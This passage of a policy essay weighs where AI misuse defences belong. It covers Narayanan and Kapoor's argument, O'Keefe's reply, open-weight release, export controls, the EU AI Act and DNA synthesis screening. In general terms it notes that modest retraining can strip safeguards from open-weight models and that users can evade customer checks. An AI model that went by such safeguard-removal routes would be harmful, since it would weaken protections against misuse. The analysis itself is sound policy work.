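Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reached a conclusion similar to INFCE's by a different argument. In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argued that a model usually lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful, because the harm depends on what the user does with the answer. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary message with a link to a malicious page. A model that is given only the message would have to refuse to write any emails to avoid helping the fraudster.

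INFCE's reasoning concerned barriers that an owner can remove. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would hold even if nobody could remove a model's safeguards, so it also applies to hosted models. They allowed a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the user intends. They thought most defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as in email scanners, though they did not call safety training useless.

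Their argument is convincing for fraud and disinformation, which need only ordinary writing, but weaker for specialised knowledge. They wrote that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist. The later filtering experiments suggest that a developer can separate some dangerous biology from a model's other abilities, at least in small models. Certainty is also too high a standard, since a safeguard can be worth having if it makes an attack less likely.

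In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system or the way people use it, and he objected to blanket statements that exclude either. His correction is sensible, and the exceptions in the original essay already cover part of it. The disagreement is mostly about how many kinds of misuse depend on knowledge that a developer can separate from ordinary skills.

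Narayanan and Kapoor also saw an advantage in hosted models, because a developer can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. They cited work that found open models added little risk in cybersecurity but substantial risk in sexual images made without consent. The cybersecurity finding predates the jumps in hacking ability that the UK AI Security Institute measured in 2026.

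In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the two men argued that restricting access could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. They preferred investing in resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Toner calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She supports limited efforts to lengthen it but warns that it may still be too short if AI advances very quickly. As with a delay at a nuclear plant, the extra time helps only if people use it, but the response to AI misuse would involve hospitals and software companies as well as diplomats.

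Casper and colleagues take a middle position. They want both open and closed models, and they consider each technical safeguard imperfect but useful in combination with others. They examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025 and found that developers report little about the safeguards that matter most for open weights. The developers of six families mentioned selecting training data for safety, but none mentioned training against tampering or releasing the model in stages. Developers may have done more than they reported, but Casper and colleagues think private companies have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for open models.

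The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls all current techniques flawed but argues that combining them in layers can offer much stronger protection. If three layers each stop nine attempts in ten and fail independently, only one attempt in a thousand gets through. But anyone running an open-weight model can switch off every layer outside the weights, and one round of retraining may weaken several of those inside. The calculation therefore fits hosted models much better, though even their layers may not fail independently, because the same trick may work against more than one.

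Gomes, a Brazilian government adviser, defends the open release of AI models and argues that restrictions may move risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. For many other countries, downloading a model is the only way to get one they control. If they can't download one, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools or to providers outside Western regulation, where there is less oversight. His argument resembles Brazil's complaint in 1979 that suppliers were keeping sensitive nuclear technology for themselves.

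Gomes's concern about dependence is reasonable, but his evidence that restrictions displace misuse is indirect. It is mostly about chip smuggling and employees using forbidden chatbots, and neither shows where someone planning an attack would go. Gomes accepts that open weights allow people to remove safeguards. He wants to build checks into the chips that run the models, and suggests an international institution with functions like the IAEA's. The plan would give inspectors something physical to check, but it would do little about chips already in use, and governments would have to accept outside monitoring of their computers.

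### What institutions can enforce in late 2026

The decision to release a model's weights has the largest effect, and companies mostly make it themselves. *Second key update*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says that 12 companies published safety frameworks in 2025, but that outsiders find it hard to verify whether companies follow them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes releasing models in tiers according to how safe they have proved, a rule that a company can apply to its own models but not to a competitor's.

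Makers of specialised biological models have done even less. According to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Among the highest-performing tools, 23 per cent had high potential for misuse, and more than 60 per cent of those were fully open-source.

Customer checks, like other access controls, work only while the developer runs the model, and customers may evade them by lying or sharing an account.

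American export controls have shown how much power a government has over a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and some of the company's own staff. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

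The department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. The episode showed that a government could make a hosted model unavailable worldwide within hours and allow it back 18 days later. It is little evidence of how well customer checks stop misuse, since nationality is a poor guide to intent.

The export rules in force in December mainly concern chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes, or are owned by companies based there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exporters now also generally need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The government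 can refuse a licence and prosecute anyone who evades the rules. By December 2025 American prosecutors had broken up one network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips, according to Gomes. These rules may slow the training of new models abroad, but they hardly affect someone who wants to alter an existing model.

The European Union has the broadest legal powers over the models themselves. Its AI Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks, whether or not it publishes the weights. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. It calls for safeguards that can withstand deliberate attacks, including fine-tuning, and that suit the way the developer releases the model. Meta, which had released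 many open-weight models, refused to sign, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that do not sign.

The Act gives the European Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the developer to restrict or recall a model. Recalling an open-weight model would stop only the official downloads.

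As Gomes points out, the rules also largely fail to cover people who remove safeguards. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and the Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on 305 million tokens, about 0.06 per cent of the 550 billion used to train them. Retraining on that scale would use about one six-hundredth of the threshold amount. A lower threshold would cover thousands of harmless adaptations and still be difficult to enforce against someone working in private.

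DNA synthesis screening avoids this problem because it works the same way whether the customer used a hosted model, an altered open-weight one or no AI at all. Companies that screen check both the requested DNA sequence and the customer before filling an order. Of these measures, screening is the closest to nuclear supply controls, since the supplier has a physical product it can withhold.

Many suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but the legal basis for screening has been weak. An American framework of 2024 relied on conditions attached to federal research funding, so it did not bind buyers without that funding, and President Trump ordered officials to revise it in May 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan still called for better screening in their later essay. Hacking requires no similar purchase that a supplier could screen. Defenders have to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use them,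 and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that many schools, hospitals and small government agencies lack the capacity to do so.
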